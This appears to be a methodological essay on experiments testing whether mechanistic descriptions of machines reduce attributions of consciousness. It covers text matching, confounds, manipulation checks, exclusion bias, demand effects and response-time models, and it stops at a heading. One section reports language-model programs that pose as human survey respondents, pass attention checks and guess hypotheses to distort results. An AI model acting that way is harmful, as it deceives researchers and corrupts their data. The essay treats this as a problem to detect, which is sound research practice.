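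The study by Hou and colleagues might still have missed a small effect. The alarming articles argued openly that AI is dangerous, and a change of wording would surely have a weaker effect. Hou and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming a typical effect of a quarter of a point on a 5-point scale, half the size they had first assumed. The number of outcomes favouring no difference then fell from 7 to 2 for language models and from 10 to 3 for recommendation systems. Their data are good evidence against effects of about half a point but much weaker evidence against effects of a quarter of a point. The most plausible effects of a mechanistic framing are no larger than that, relative to the width of the scale.

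Hou and colleagues did not measure attributed consciousness, so their result does not test Adleberg's hypothesis. They did not ask whether an AI feels, thinks or wants anything. In the closest question, participants ranked how responsible the AI system, its user and its developer were for a harm.

Their texts also show how even careful editing can change the facts in a description. The anthropomorphic article on how language models work describes understanding the models as a step towards "controlling future models", while the other version describes it as a step towards "improving the reliability of future models". A later passage about stopping a superintelligence from "going rogue" becomes one about ensuring "predictable and reliable outcomes". These edits remove a worry about losing control, which was a topic in the questionnaire. The non-anthropomorphic version also gives more detail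 about what happens in each layer of the network, and mentions developers in places where the other version mentions only the model.

To check that both versions contain the same facts, researchers can give each version to two people who don't know the hypothesis and ask them to list every fact in it. Any fact listed for only one version needs to be added to the other or removed.

### A shared script, a different order or a different task

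Another method is to give everyone the same script except for one section. Chen and colleagues did this in their videos, which shared an introduction, a conclusion and a passage on how language models learn. They based the differing section on Dennett's three stances, using the physical stance for the machine video, the design stance for the tool video and the intentional stance for the companion video. This confines the confounds to one section, where researchers can look for them. Chen and colleagues did so by identifying the capacities that the companion video mentioned.

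Their comparison group, which saw no video, was less well matched. People who watched a video were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 against 4.47 out of 7) and spent about twice as long on the study. The text for a neutral arm should therefore be as long as the text for the other arms.

Researchers can also give everyone the same two passages, one about the parts and one about the behaviour, but vary which comes first. Everyone has read the same facts by the end, so missing facts can't explain a difference between the two groups' final ratings. Adleberg's view that first impressions persist suggests that the order will matter, but the last passage will be freshest in people's minds, which could cancel the effect of the first. To measure the first passage's effect before people read the second, researchers could ask for an extra rating between the two. They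 should ask only a random half of the participants, because people may stick to a number they have already given.

The strictest method gives everyone the same text, describing both the machine's parts and its behaviour, and varies the questions they answer afterwards. One group answers questions such as "Which part starts the wheels?" while another answers questions such as "Where did the machine go?" Hou and colleagues asked three comprehension questions after each article, and a framing study could use such questions to create the two framings. The main risk is that questions about parts are harder. If hard questions of any kind distract people from thinking about minds, the parts group will give lower ratings for that reason. A pretest should check that people get both sets of questions right equally often, and a neutral group could answer questions about names and places.

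| Method | What both groups share | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Inside or outside pictures | The whole text | Faces, people and behaviour visible in only one picture, and a text that may already have lowered everyone's ratings |
| Sentence-by-sentence rewriting | Topic, order and most of the facts | Small changes of fact, implied ability and mentions of people |
| Shared script with one distinct section | Everything outside that section | Everything inside it, including how the system works |
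| Same passages in a different order | All the facts, by the end | Which passage is freshest in memory |
| Same text with a different task | Every word of the text | Difficulty of the task, and hints about what the researcher considers important |

A shared script will probably produce the largest effect, but that effect is also the easiest to explain by unequal information. Changing the task eliminates that explanation but weakens the framing. A researcher who can run two experiments should use each method once, since neither weakness would easily explain a drop in both.

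### Eight confounds and how to pretest for them

A confound is a difference between the texts, other than the framing, that could change the answers. Eight confounds are especially likely when only one text explains how the system works.

| Confound | How it could change attributions | Pretest |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A longer text tires readers | Count the words and time the reading |
| Difficulty | Hard reading leaves less attention for anything else | Ask how easy the text was, and check comprehension |
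| Jargon | Technical words make a system sound cold or lifeless | Ask readers to underline words they wouldn't use themselves |
| Implied ability | A system that sounds clumsy seems less likely to have a mind | Ask how fast and how well it does what the text describes |
| Humanlikeness | People more readily attribute feelings to things that resemble them | Ask what they pictured, and whether it had a face or limbs |
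| Determinism | A thing that always responds the same way seems less free and less conscious | Ask whether it would do the same if the same thing happened again |
| Number of parts | People may deny consciousness to anything obviously made of parts | Ask roughly how many parts it has |
| Mention of a designer | Readers may credit the behaviour to the designer | Ask whether someone decided in advance what it would do |

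It is easy to overlook when only one description mentions a designer. Hou and colleagues rewrote one sentence so that recommendation systems that "make predictions" became algorithms that "companies use to make predictions". The new wording is accurate, but it gives readers someone else to hold responsible for what the system does. If one description includes a designer, the other should too, in the same words.

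Pretest participants should not take part in the main study. Each reads one text and answers the background questions. If the answers differ between texts, the researcher rewrites whatever caused the difference and tests the new version on new readers. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, because with 100 readers per text, the researcher can estimate each difference only to within about 0.28 standard deviations. The main study should therefore repeat the most important background questions after its ratings.

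Dafoe and colleagues recommend pretest questions about beliefs that the text is likely to change and that could affect the final answer, but that are not consequences of the factor under study. The last requirement is difficult to meet here. If a mechanistic framing makes a system seem less like an agent, that fits Adleberg's explanation of the effect and is not a flaw in the text. The framing could also have its effect partly by making the system seem less human or less free. Researchers should therefore use pretests to ask about facts, such as whether the machine has a face, and leave general impressions for the main study.

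Researchers can't remove every difference in how many parts the descriptions mention, because a description has to mention parts to explain anything by them. But every version can state how many parts the system has, so readers will agree about the number even if only some of them are thinking about it.

### Separating two confounds with a factorial design

When rewriting can't remove a confound, researchers can vary it on purpose. In a factorial design, they vary two or more features independently and test every combination. Suppose that a mechanistic description suggests both that a machine has many parts and that its responses never vary. Four versions of the description would produce four average ratings of how likely it is that the machine feels pain, as in this invented example:

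| | Responses vary | Responses never vary |
|---|---|---|
| Few parts | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Many parts | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Having many parts lowers the rating by 0.1 in both columns, and unvarying responses lower it by 0.6 in both rows. A researcher who compared only the top left and bottom right cells would have found a drop of 0.7 without knowing how much each feature contributed. The four cells can also show an interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on the other. If the bottom right average were 1.9, having many parts would lower the rating by 0.1 when responses vary but by 0.7 when they don't. The researcher should then report both figures, because their average would not be accurate for either case.

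*Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) proposes related designs in which researchers give some participants information about a possible intermediate step and withhold it from others. A framing study could compare mechanistic and non-mechanistic texts twice. In the first comparison, neither text reveals whether the machine's responses vary. In the second, both texts contain the sentence "It sometimes responds differently to the same thing." If the mechanistic framing lowered ratings by 0.5 points in the first comparison and by 0.1 in the second, most of its effect would depend on what readers assume about determinism. The remaining 0.1 would estimate the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of the framing when that assumption is held fixed. This works only if readers believe the added sentence, so researchers have to ask them whether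 they do.

Each added feature doubles the number of versions, so with the same number of participants, each version gets half as many readers. Two features are usually enough, and the pretest can show which two to choose.

### A worked example

The Velm is an invented machine, so nobody has an opinion about it beforehand. Each text below has 80 words. All three begin with the same 35:

> The Velm is a suitcase-sized machine that moves around a public garden. It contains motors, switches and a camera. It often rolls away from people who touch it and keeps its distance when they return.

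In every arm, the second sentence draws some attention to the parts, which could weaken the framing slightly. It is there because readers might otherwise imagine that the machine contains a brain or a hidden operator.

The mechanistic text continues:

> Whenever a hand presses a switch, the switch starts the motors, which turn the wheels. It also makes the camera store a picture of the person. Whenever the camera matches that picture, it closes another switch, and the motors turn the wheels the other way.

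The non-mechanistic text continues:

> One morning a visitor put a hand on it beside the small pond, and it rolled off towards the tall hedge. When the same visitor came back that afternoon, it turned around on the gravel path and rolled to the far side of the lawn.

The neutral text continues:

> The garden has a small pond, a tall hedge and a gravel path that leads to a lawn. It opens every morning and closes every afternoon. Visitors can come in through its two gates and sit on benches on the far side of the lawn.

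None of the texts mentions a designer or uses words such as "wants", "remembers" or "afraid". "Keeps its distance" comes close to describing an aim, but the phrase appears in all three. The mechanistic and non-mechanistic texts describe the same events, so an auditor can compare them step by step.

| Event | Mechanistic text | Non-mechanistic text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone touches the Velm | A switch starts the motors, which turn the wheels | It rolls off towards the hedge | A general rule against a single occasion |
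| The person is away | The camera has stored a picture | Nothing | Only one group learns how the machine tells people apart |
| The person returns | The camera matches the picture and the wheels turn the other way | It turns around and rolls across the lawn | A general rule again, and only one group learns where the machine goes |

The worst flaw is the word "whenever". It turns the mechanistic text into a description of a machine that must respond in the same way every time, which also contradicts "often" in the shared opening. The non-mechanistic text describes what happened on one day and leaves open what would happen on another. Björnsson and Shepherd's participants rated a humanoid as less conscious when its behaviour never varied, so this one word could lower the ratings without any help from the parts. The repair is to tell the mechanistic story as a single occasion too:

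> One morning a visitor's hand pressed a switch, which started the motors and turned the wheels. The switch also made the camera store the visitor's picture. That afternoon the camera matched the picture, another switch closed, and the motors turned the wheels the other way.

This version has the same word count as before and still refers to parts nine times, so the framing is no weaker. A pretest should confirm that readers of all three texts now give similar answers when asked whether the Velm would do the same thing again.

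The descriptions still differ in two smaller ways. After the shared opening, sentences average 15 words in the mechanistic text and 22.5 in the non-mechanistic text, so the non-mechanistic text may be harder to read even though its words are simpler. The non-mechanistic and neutral texts also mention a pond and hedge that the mechanistic text leaves out, which may make their scenes easier to picture. If the pretest shows that either difference matters, the researcher can split the long sentences or move the scenery into the shared opening.

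The stored picture is harder to deal with. Readers of the non-mechanistic text know that the Velm has a camera, but not that it recognises people by matching pictures, and some may imagine something closer to human memory. Adding the stored picture to their text would make it mechanistic. Instead, after both groups answer, the researcher can show each group the other's passage and ask for a second rating. If the groups still differ once everyone knows about the picture, the difference can't be due to that missing fact.

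## Checking that participants read, understood and took up the framing

Even if the three texts about the Velm match perfectly, the ratings can mislead. Participants may skim or misunderstand the text, or read about switches and motors and still picture a shy animal. They may guess what the researcher hopes to find, and some may be bots. Researchers can't detect these problems from the ratings alone, so each needs its own check. They also have to be careful how they act on the checks, because the common practice of excluding participants who fail can create an effect where there was none.

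### Did readers think about the parts?

A study needs a manipulation check, a question that tests whether the text had its intended immediate effect. If readers of the mechanistic text didn't think about the system's parts more than other readers did, equal ratings of pain wouldn't be evidence for or against Adleberg's hypothesis.

The best-known ready-made measure is the InStance test, which Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* It is the original version of the photograph-and-slider test that Spatola and colleagues used. Its 34 scenarios show a humanoid robot called iCub. In one scenario, the mechanistic sentence describes iCub as unbalanced for a moment, and the mentalistic one describes it as trying to cheat by looking at an opponent's cards. Scores run from 0 (completely mechanistic) to 100 (completely mentalistic).

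The 106 Italian speakers who took the test averaged 40.7, slightly on the mechanistic side, but the averages for single scenarios ranged from 10 to 78. Among the 89 people who were unfamiliar with robots, answers clustered at the two ends of the scale, so few were close to the overall average. The average also lacks a benchmark, because when Marchesi and colleagues tried the test with a human actor, participants found the task very strange and thought the actor seemed robotic.

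While developing the test, the researchers had 14 people with philosophy degrees read the sentences without the pictures and rate them from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, but the supposedly mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle. The researchers then rewrote 15 of the 35 pairs they had at that stage. Anyone who writes a mechanistic description could usefully have strangers rate it in the same way.

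Spatola and colleagues later shortened the test to 12 scenarios. Scores averaged 51 for the six scenarios that showed the robot with people and 31 for the six that showed it alone, so two groups' scores can be compared only if both groups saw the same scenarios.

The test is a poor check on whether readers took up a framing of the Velm or the Chinese Room, because all its questions are about iCub. It may also respond weakly to what people have just seen. In *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues (2021) had people watch the real iCub apparently playing solitaire. In one session it repeated a single pattern of head and eye movements, and in the other it reproduced a person's varied movements. Participants took half of the test after each session. The 34 people averaged 43.8 after the repetitive behaviour and 43.4 after the humanlike behaviour. The published standard deviations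 imply that the true difference was probably less than 4 points either way. A second analysis covered the 21 people with a clear leaning and counted only which sentence each answer favoured. Their choices did shift towards the behaviour they had just watched. Everyone saw both behaviours, so the first may also have influenced answers after the second.

The slider can also misreport a framing's effect because it treats mechanistic and mentalistic explanations as opposites, an assumption that Spatola and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a reader rates, from 1 to 7, how well the Velm is explained by its parts and how well it is explained by its aims. Without a framing, the reader rates both at 4. After the mechanistic text, the rating for parts rises to 6 and the rating for aims stays at 4. On a single slider, this reader would move towards the mechanistic end and seem to have lost some belief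 in the Velm's aims, although that belief hasn't changed. Separate ratings avoid this mistake. Thellman and colleagues collected such ratings by asking participants to judge seven types of explanation one by one. They also asked participants how confident they were, and participants were less confident about the robot than about the person, a difference that the explanation ratings did not show.

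For the Velm, the simplest check is to ask participants two questions: "While reading, how much did you think about the machine's parts?" and "How much did you think about where it went and when?" Neither question mentions aims, because the non-mechanistic text contains no mental words. A reader can think about the machine's movements around the garden, as the researcher intended, and still not believe that it wants anything.

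### Explanations in the participants' own words

A participant who had never thought about the Velm's parts may do so once a rating question mentions them. Researchers can avoid this by asking participants to explain in their own words, much as Heider and Simmel asked viewers to write down what happened in the film. A participant might write "the camera recognised him", "it rolled off again" or "it was scared of him".

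Two raters then read the answers without knowing the hypothesis or which text each person saw. They record separately whether an answer mentions parts, the behaviour of the whole machine, or aims and feelings. One answer can mention all three. Cohen's kappa measures how well the raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

**Kappa** = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

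If the raters agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75, which is usually good enough. A lower figure suggests the coding rules are unclear.

The raters may still guess which text someone read, because people repeat words they have just seen. Someone who writes "the switch started the motors" may only be remembering the text. It is better to ask about an event that none of the texts described, such as "One day the Velm stopped beside a bench. Why might it have done that?" An answer about a flat battery or a blocked wheel would show that the reader was thinking about parts without help from the text.

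Free-text answers take longer to score and are easier to produce with a chatbot. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of participants on a large platform reported using AI for open-ended questions, and notes that AI-written answers are more alike than human-written ones. If many participants used AI, the two groups' explanations could look similar even though the framing had worked.

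Both kinds of check should come after the ratings of pain and happiness, because explaining the Velm's behaviour could change how people think about the Velm. But the ratings could then influence the explanations. The cleanest solution is to check uptake in a separate sample that reads the same texts but never rates consciousness.

### Comprehension questions and the trouble with exclusions

A comprehension question asks for something stated in the text, such as what the Velm's camera stored. Many researchers, including Hou and colleagues, drop participants who get too many such questions wrong. This is risky because the groups have read different texts by then, and the text can affect who fails.

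In this invented example, the framing has no effect. In each group of 100 people, the technically minded half rate the Velm's pain 2 and the other half rate it 4, whichever text they read. The question about the mechanistic text is hard, and 25 of the less technical readers get it wrong. Everyone passes the question about the non-mechanistic text.

| Group | Technical readers kept | Other readers kept | Average before exclusions | Average after exclusions |
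|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 50 | 25 | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| Non-mechanistic | 50 | 50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The exclusions alone produced a drop of 0.33 points, about as large as the real effect such a study is designed to detect. Equal pass rates would not remove the problem. If 25 technical readers had failed the question about the non-mechanistic text, perhaps from boredom, both groups would keep 75 people. The non-mechanistic average would then be 3.33, and the false drop would double to 0.67.

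This mistake is common. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) examined 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals. In 35 of them, the researchers had dropped participants or adjusted their results based on something the treatment could have affected.

Montgomery and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how badly this can distort a result. They recruited 1,234 people online and showed them a short biography of a state supreme court judge. Half also read that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. This sentence lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.21 points on a 4-point scale. Yet among people who afterwards placed the judge close to their own politics, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The sentence had made the judge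 look more conservative, so the people in this subgroup who had read it were more conservative than those who had not, and the two groups were no longer comparable.

Statistical adjustment has the same flaw. When Montgomery and colleagues controlled for how far from their own politics people placed the judge, the estimated effect shrank to 0.06 points. Controlling for how much participants thought about the Velm's parts could make a real effect disappear in the same way.

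The main analysis should therefore include everyone the researcher assigned to a group. People who ignored the text will dilute the effect. If one reader in ten ignored it, a true drop of 0.30 points would shrink to 0.27. But that error is small and its direction is known, whereas excluding people can bias the result in either direction.

Researchers can safely screen out careless readers before showing them any framing. Everyone first reads a short unrelated passage, such as a train timetable, and only those who correctly answer a question about it are randomly assigned to a framing. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, warn that early questions can change how people react to the treatment. A question about a timetable shouldn't do that here, but one about whether robots have feelings might.

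Researchers can leave the framing text on the screen and let participants retry a comprehension question until they get it right. Some will give up, which can bias the result just as excluding them would. A report should therefore state how many people started and finished in each group.

### Did participants guess the purpose?

A participant who realises that the study is about mechanistic descriptions may give the Velm a low rating to help the researchers. Psychologists call this a demand effect. It would be hard to distinguish from a real framing effect, because both would lower ratings in the mechanistic group.

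The best evidence suggests that demand effects in online surveys are usually small. In *Demand effects in survey experiments* (2019), Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the results, and even paying people to answer as expected did not consistently do so. But those experiments mostly concerned matters on which people already had views, such as military action. Someone who has just heard of the Velm may have no view yet and could be easier to sway.

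Showing each person only one framing hides most of the design, because people who never see the other text have little reason to suspect that the wording matters. The familiar items and control properties also help, because a survey that asks whether a rock weighs more than a car doesn't look like a study of machine minds. At the end, researchers can ask participants what they thought the study was about and have the answers coded by raters who don't know which text each person read. They should report how many people in each group guessed correctly but keep those people in the analysis, because the text may have affected who guessed correctly.

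Researchers can measure demand effects directly with Mummolo and Peterson's method, by telling a random subset of each group that they expect mechanistic descriptions to lower the ratings. Suppose the mechanistic framing lowers ratings by 0.30 points among people who were told nothing and by 0.35 among those who were told. Telling people the hypothesis then adds only 0.05 points to the effect, so participants guessing it on their own is unlikely to account for most of the 0.30.

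### Are the participants people?

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that uses a language model to complete surveys while posing as a person of a given age, education and party. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Researchers can therefore no longer treat a correct answer to "please select 7" as evidence of a human participant.

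Its behaviour in experiments is more worrying for a framing study, because programs like this one can inflate an effect or produce a false one, while careless humans tend to hide a real effect. Westwood gave the program an experiment on whether Americans would support a military strike on a country, depending on whether the country was a democracy. Afterwards, it correctly guessed the experiment's purpose in more than 84% of trials. Its support for a strike differed by 34 percentage points between the two versions of the text, compared with 9 points among the people in Mummolo and Peterson's study. In a second experiment, on welfare, the program exaggerated the effect by only 3 points.

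How much this matters depends on how many such programs are taking surveys, and the estimates conflict. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11–16% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and at most 1% everywhere else. The flagged answers looked more like those of older, cruder bots than those of language models. But *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6–41% of participants on seven platforms failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Careless people may fail more often at home than under supervision, so some of those who failed online could be human.

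Gordon and colleagues' low figures also come from an interested party. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the survey company Prolific funded the study and built its detector, and Westwood objects that outside researchers cannot examine the detector. In a test, it caught all 125 AI-completed surveys and wrongly flagged none of the 124 human ones. However, a detector that missed 1% of AI-completed surveys would still have about a 28% chance of catching all 125.

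Participants who ask a chatbot for help are a separate problem, and the evidence on them is better. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to 712,930 survey submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those submissions. The true rate of AI use could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services.

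More than half of the AI-assisted submissions included AI-supplied answers to subjective questions, such as those about attitudes or preferences. About half involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-assisted answers does not screen. Forbidding AI use is also a weak deterrent, since researchers paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions where Sehgal and colleagues could see that the instructions prohibited it.

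Survey panels now rely less on trick questions and more on knowing who their members are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that a program that can finish one survey would still struggle on a managed panel, where it would have to build a credible account history and get past checks on devices and unusual answer patterns. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction between completing one survey and lasting on a panel is sound, and Westwood did not test the program inside such a panel. Researchers can also add their own test. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) describes a visual puzzle that 181 of 182 participants solved in about 11 seconds on average. This shows that the puzzle is easy for people, but a good test must also be hard for bots.

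Automated answers are a particular risk when the questions concern AI minds. Westwood's program never agreed with two statements on a scale measuring a desire for chaos, probably because of the language model's safety training. A program might also have a trained answer to whether language models feel pain, and give that answer regardless of which description it read. If 16% of respondents were programs that always answered 1, a true drop of 0.17 points would shrink to 0.14. If those programs instead guessed the hypothesis and rated the system 2 points lower after the mechanistic text, they would create a drop of 0.32 points even if the framing had no effect on people. If 1% of respondents were such programs, the false drop would be 0.02 points.

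The choice of panel therefore matters more than any single attention check. Björnsson and Shepherd used Mechanical Turk before such programs existed, and anyone repeating their study should recruit elsewhere. Checks for automation should come before the framing, with the other screening questions, so that they can't exclude different kinds of people from each group. Repeating the experiment with a smaller group in a supervised room, without phones, would also be worthwhile. The group may be too small to confirm a subtle effect, but the results could show that a large effect came from automated answers.

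## Using response times as evidence

Researchers have timed answers to look for inclinations that people suppress before answering. This method produced the best-known experimental evidence for the AGENCY model. Adleberg's second prediction, that people shown the outside of the Chinese Room will be slower to deny that it feels pain, also relies on it. But any hard decision takes time, whether or not the person had to suppress anything.

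### The 2011 experiment

Arico and colleagues showed participants 120 pairs, each an entity and a property, and gave them two seconds to accept or reject each pair. Adleberg lists eight categories of entity (mammals, birds, insects, plants, artifacts, vehicles, natural objects that move and natural objects that don't) and eight properties ("feels pain", "feels happy", "feels anger", "feels pride", "hunts", "is a living thing", "made of metal" and "is colored white").

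For the main analysis, the researchers combined pain, happiness and anger and compared four of the categories. The AGENCY model predicts that people will be inclined to attribute feelings to insects, because insects have eyes, move in distinctive ways and interact with other things. It predicts no such inclination for the other three categories.

| Category | Pairs accepted (pain, happiness or anger) |
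|---|---|
| Insects | 70% |
| Plants | 10% |
| Vehicles | 6% |
| Natural objects that move | 6% |

When participants did reject a feeling, they took longer over insects than over vehicles or moving natural objects.

The percentages fit the model, and the low figure for moving natural objects suggests that movement alone is not enough. But the percentages also fit the simpler explanation that many people believe insects have feelings. The 70% is an average across three feelings, so it may also hide large differences between them. People might readily accept that a wasp feels anger but hesitate to say that a beetle feels happy. The response times matter because they seem to show an inclination to say yes even in people who said no.

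### Words or pictures, and the plants

Later accounts of the experiment differ on whether participants saw words, as Adleberg says, or pictures, as Björnsson and Shepherd say. The abstract of the 2011 paper doesn't specify the format. Words seem somewhat more likely, because Adleberg describes the materials in more detail and the passage that Björnsson and Shepherd quote refers only to "cues", to which they added "the pictures" in brackets.

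Whether participants saw words or pictures matters because the model is about features that trigger a response automatically. A photograph of an ant shows its eyes, but the word "ant" shows neither eyes nor movement. If participants read words, they had to rely on memory, so the experiment tested what they already associated with ants. The format would also be a problem in a study of the Chinese Room, because nobody has memories of one and participants could respond only to the cues in the description or picture they were given.

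The accounts also differ about plants. Björnsson and Shepherd report that participants were slow to reject feelings for plants as well as insects. Adleberg mentions slow rejections only for insects. Adleberg's comparison of response times covers only insects, vehicles and moving natural objects, although the comparison of percentages also includes plants. Leaving plants out of the response-time comparison would make sense if participants were slow to reject feelings for them too, so the two accounts are compatible, and the data probably do show slow rejections for plants.

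The slow rejections for plants are hard to explain under the AGENCY model. A plant has no eyes and doesn't visibly interact with anything, so people should have no inclination to attribute feelings to it, and therefore nothing to suppress. Defenders could say that some plants do move, or that people class all living things as agents to some degree. But the more things defenders count as weak agents, the less a slow rejection can test the model. A simpler possibility is that people find it slightly harder to decide whether a living thing has feelings than whether a truck does.

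### From a slow "no" to a suppressed "yes"

In a passage that Björnsson and Shepherd quote, Arico and colleagues reasoned that people are inclined to attribute feelings to an insect, but other processes oppose that inclination. They argued that this conflict produces "an uncertainty that takes time to resolve", so people answer more slowly.

It is reasonable to predict that people who suppress an inclination to say "yes" will take longer to say "no". Inferring a suppressed inclination from a slow "no" is risky, because something else could have slowed the answer. The inference works only if slow rejections would be much less common without such an inclination.

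*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) tested this kind of reasoning on choices about money. In one experiment, 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous way of dividing money with someone else. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1 seconds, which made selfishness look like the first impulse. But people had chosen selfishly 64% of the time, so more of the easy choices were selfish. When the researchers compared choices that were equally difficult for the person making them, selfish and generous choices took equally long.

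They then reversed the pattern in a second experiment by changing the options. In it, 175 people decided how much of 40 points to put into a pot shared by four. Each point put in earned every member 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 points, depending on the round. At 0.3, where givers lost 0.7 points for each point they put in, the faster half of the participants gave 14% of their points and the slower half gave 38%. At 0.9, where givers lost only 0.1, the faster half gave 70% and the slower half 58%. Whether people appear selfish or generous by instinct therefore depends on which return the experimenter chooses.

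Participants in these experiments were generally slower when they made a choice that was uncommon for them. The 2011 results show the same pattern. Participants said no about 30% of the time for insects and about 94% of the time for vehicles, so we should expect slower rejections for insects even if nobody suppressed an inclination to say yes.

### One process that gives slow rejections

A drift-diffusion model shows how this can happen. It describes a decision between two answers as a single process of gathering evidence. A running total starts midway between a "yes" boundary and a "no" boundary, and the person answers when the total reaches either one. *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy* explains that the drift is the average amount of evidence gathered per unit of time, and that the distance between the boundaries reflects how cautious the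 person is. The total also varies randomly, so the same person can answer the same question differently on different occasions.

Suppose that the boundaries are 2 units apart, the noise is 1 and time is in seconds. A negative drift *v* means that the evidence favours "no". The formula for the share of answers, which *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (2016) gives in a more general form, and the formula for the average time then become:

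**Share of "yes" answers** = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2*v*))

**Mean decision time** = tanh(*v*) ÷ *v*

Here e is about 2.718, and tanh is a standard function on scientific calculators. A clear case, such as whether a truck feels pain, might have a drift of −1.5. The share of "yes" answers is then 1 ÷ (1 + 20.1), or about 5%, and the mean decision time is 0.905 ÷ 1.5 = 0.60 seconds. A closer case might have a drift of −0.5, which raises the share of "yes" answers to 1 ÷ (1 + 2.7), or about 27%, and the mean decision time to 0.462 ÷ 0.5 = 0.92 seconds.

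When the total starts midway between the boundaries, "yes" and "no" answers to the same question take equally long on average. People therefore take 0.32 seconds longer to say no in the closer case. In the model, this delay occurs because the evidence is weaker, so the total takes longer to reach a boundary. The model doesn't include a quick inclination that a slower process overrides.

The same formulas can be used to work backward from each percentage in the 2011 experiment to the drift that would produce it and the corresponding decision time.

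| Category | "Yes" answers observed | Drift that would produce them | Decision time the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 70% | +0.42 | 0.94 s |
| Plants | 10% | −1.10 | 0.73 s |
| Vehicles, moving natural objects | 6% | −1.38 | 0.64 s |

The percentages alone predict slower rejections for insects. They also predict slightly slower ones for plants, which the AGENCY model does not. The calculation is rough, because it treats every pair in a category as equally hard for everyone. If the 70% came from people certain that insects have feelings and the rest from people equally certain that they don't, both groups would answer quickly. Still, the calculation shows that the slow rejections add little evidence beyond the percentages.

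Adleberg's second prediction has the same weakness. If an inside picture makes it more obvious that the Chinese Room feels nothing, the drift might change from −0.5 to −1.5. People shown the outside picture would then take longer to say no, as Adleberg predicts, but only because they found the question harder. Since the slower answers would follow from the difference in attributions, they would not be independent evidence about what caused it.

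### What an initial inclination would look like

The drift-diffusion model can also represent an inclination that comes before the evidence, by starting the running total closer to one boundary. Suppose the drift is still −0.5, the "yes" boundary is 1 unit above the midpoint, and the total starts 0.4 units above the midpoint. Then 48% of answers are "yes", and these take 0.62 seconds on average, compared with 1.13 seconds for "no" answers.

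The difference between "yes" and "no" times is more informative than a slow "no" alone. If people are just unsure, the two answers should take about equally long when responses are evenly split. Krajbich and colleagues found this among people who chose each option about equally often. If people start out inclined to say yes, "yes" should be clearly faster. Researchers should therefore find pairs that divide opinion and report the times for both answers. Huebner's human with a processor for a brain is a good candidate.

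A faster "yes" wouldn't prove that people were inclined to say it because they classed the system as an agent. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and they would also be quicker to accept that the Chinese Room weighs more than a car. To support the agent explanation, the difference in speed has to be larger for pain than for control properties that divide opinion equally.

The response times also wouldn't show that two separate processes were at work, because one process with a shifted starting point produces the same pattern. Adleberg's argument requires only that people are inclined to attribute consciousness and that a mechanistic description removes that inclination, so it doesn't depend on there being two processes.

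### When timing can still help

Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) replied in *Rethinking fast and slow* that Krajbich and colleagues had criticised only one way of using response times. Many theorists who believe in two processes create a conflict on purpose and measure how much it slows people down, rather than labelling fast answers intuitive and slow ones deliberate.

In one problem, there is a 99.5% chance that Paul is a nurse, but his description sounds more like a doctor. Most people go by the description. In an experiment by De Neys and Glumicic, people took about five seconds longer to do so when the percentage conflicted with the description than when it agreed. Both groups of answers followed the description, so the extra time can't come from comparing two kinds of answer. The delay suggests that people noticed the conflict even though they then ignored the percentage.

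Pennycook and colleagues accept that a model with one process can also explain this delay, but they think another result is harder for it to explain. Making the percentage less extreme reduced the delay for people who went by the description, but didn't change the response times of those who went by the percentage. The researchers think the second group's response time depends mainly on how long it takes to override the description, which had stayed the same.

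A study of consciousness could create a conflict in a similar way, by showing two groups the same robot, with its eyes visible to one group and covered for the other. If people who saw the eyes were slower to answer "no" to "feels pain" but not to "weighs more than a car", that would support the claim that eyes affect judgments about pain, even among people who say the robot feels none. It would not show whether the eyes created an inclination to answer "yes" that people overrode or just made the decision closer.

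Response times may also reveal an effect of framing when too few people say yes for the answers to show it. Suppose a mechanistic framing strengthens the drift from −1.5 to −2.5. The share of "yes" answers falls from 5% to less than 1%, a difference that a small study would probably miss. The mean decision time falls from 0.60 to 0.39 seconds, which may be easier to detect. This works only if the framing doesn't also make people faster on the control properties.

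### Comparing only the people who said no

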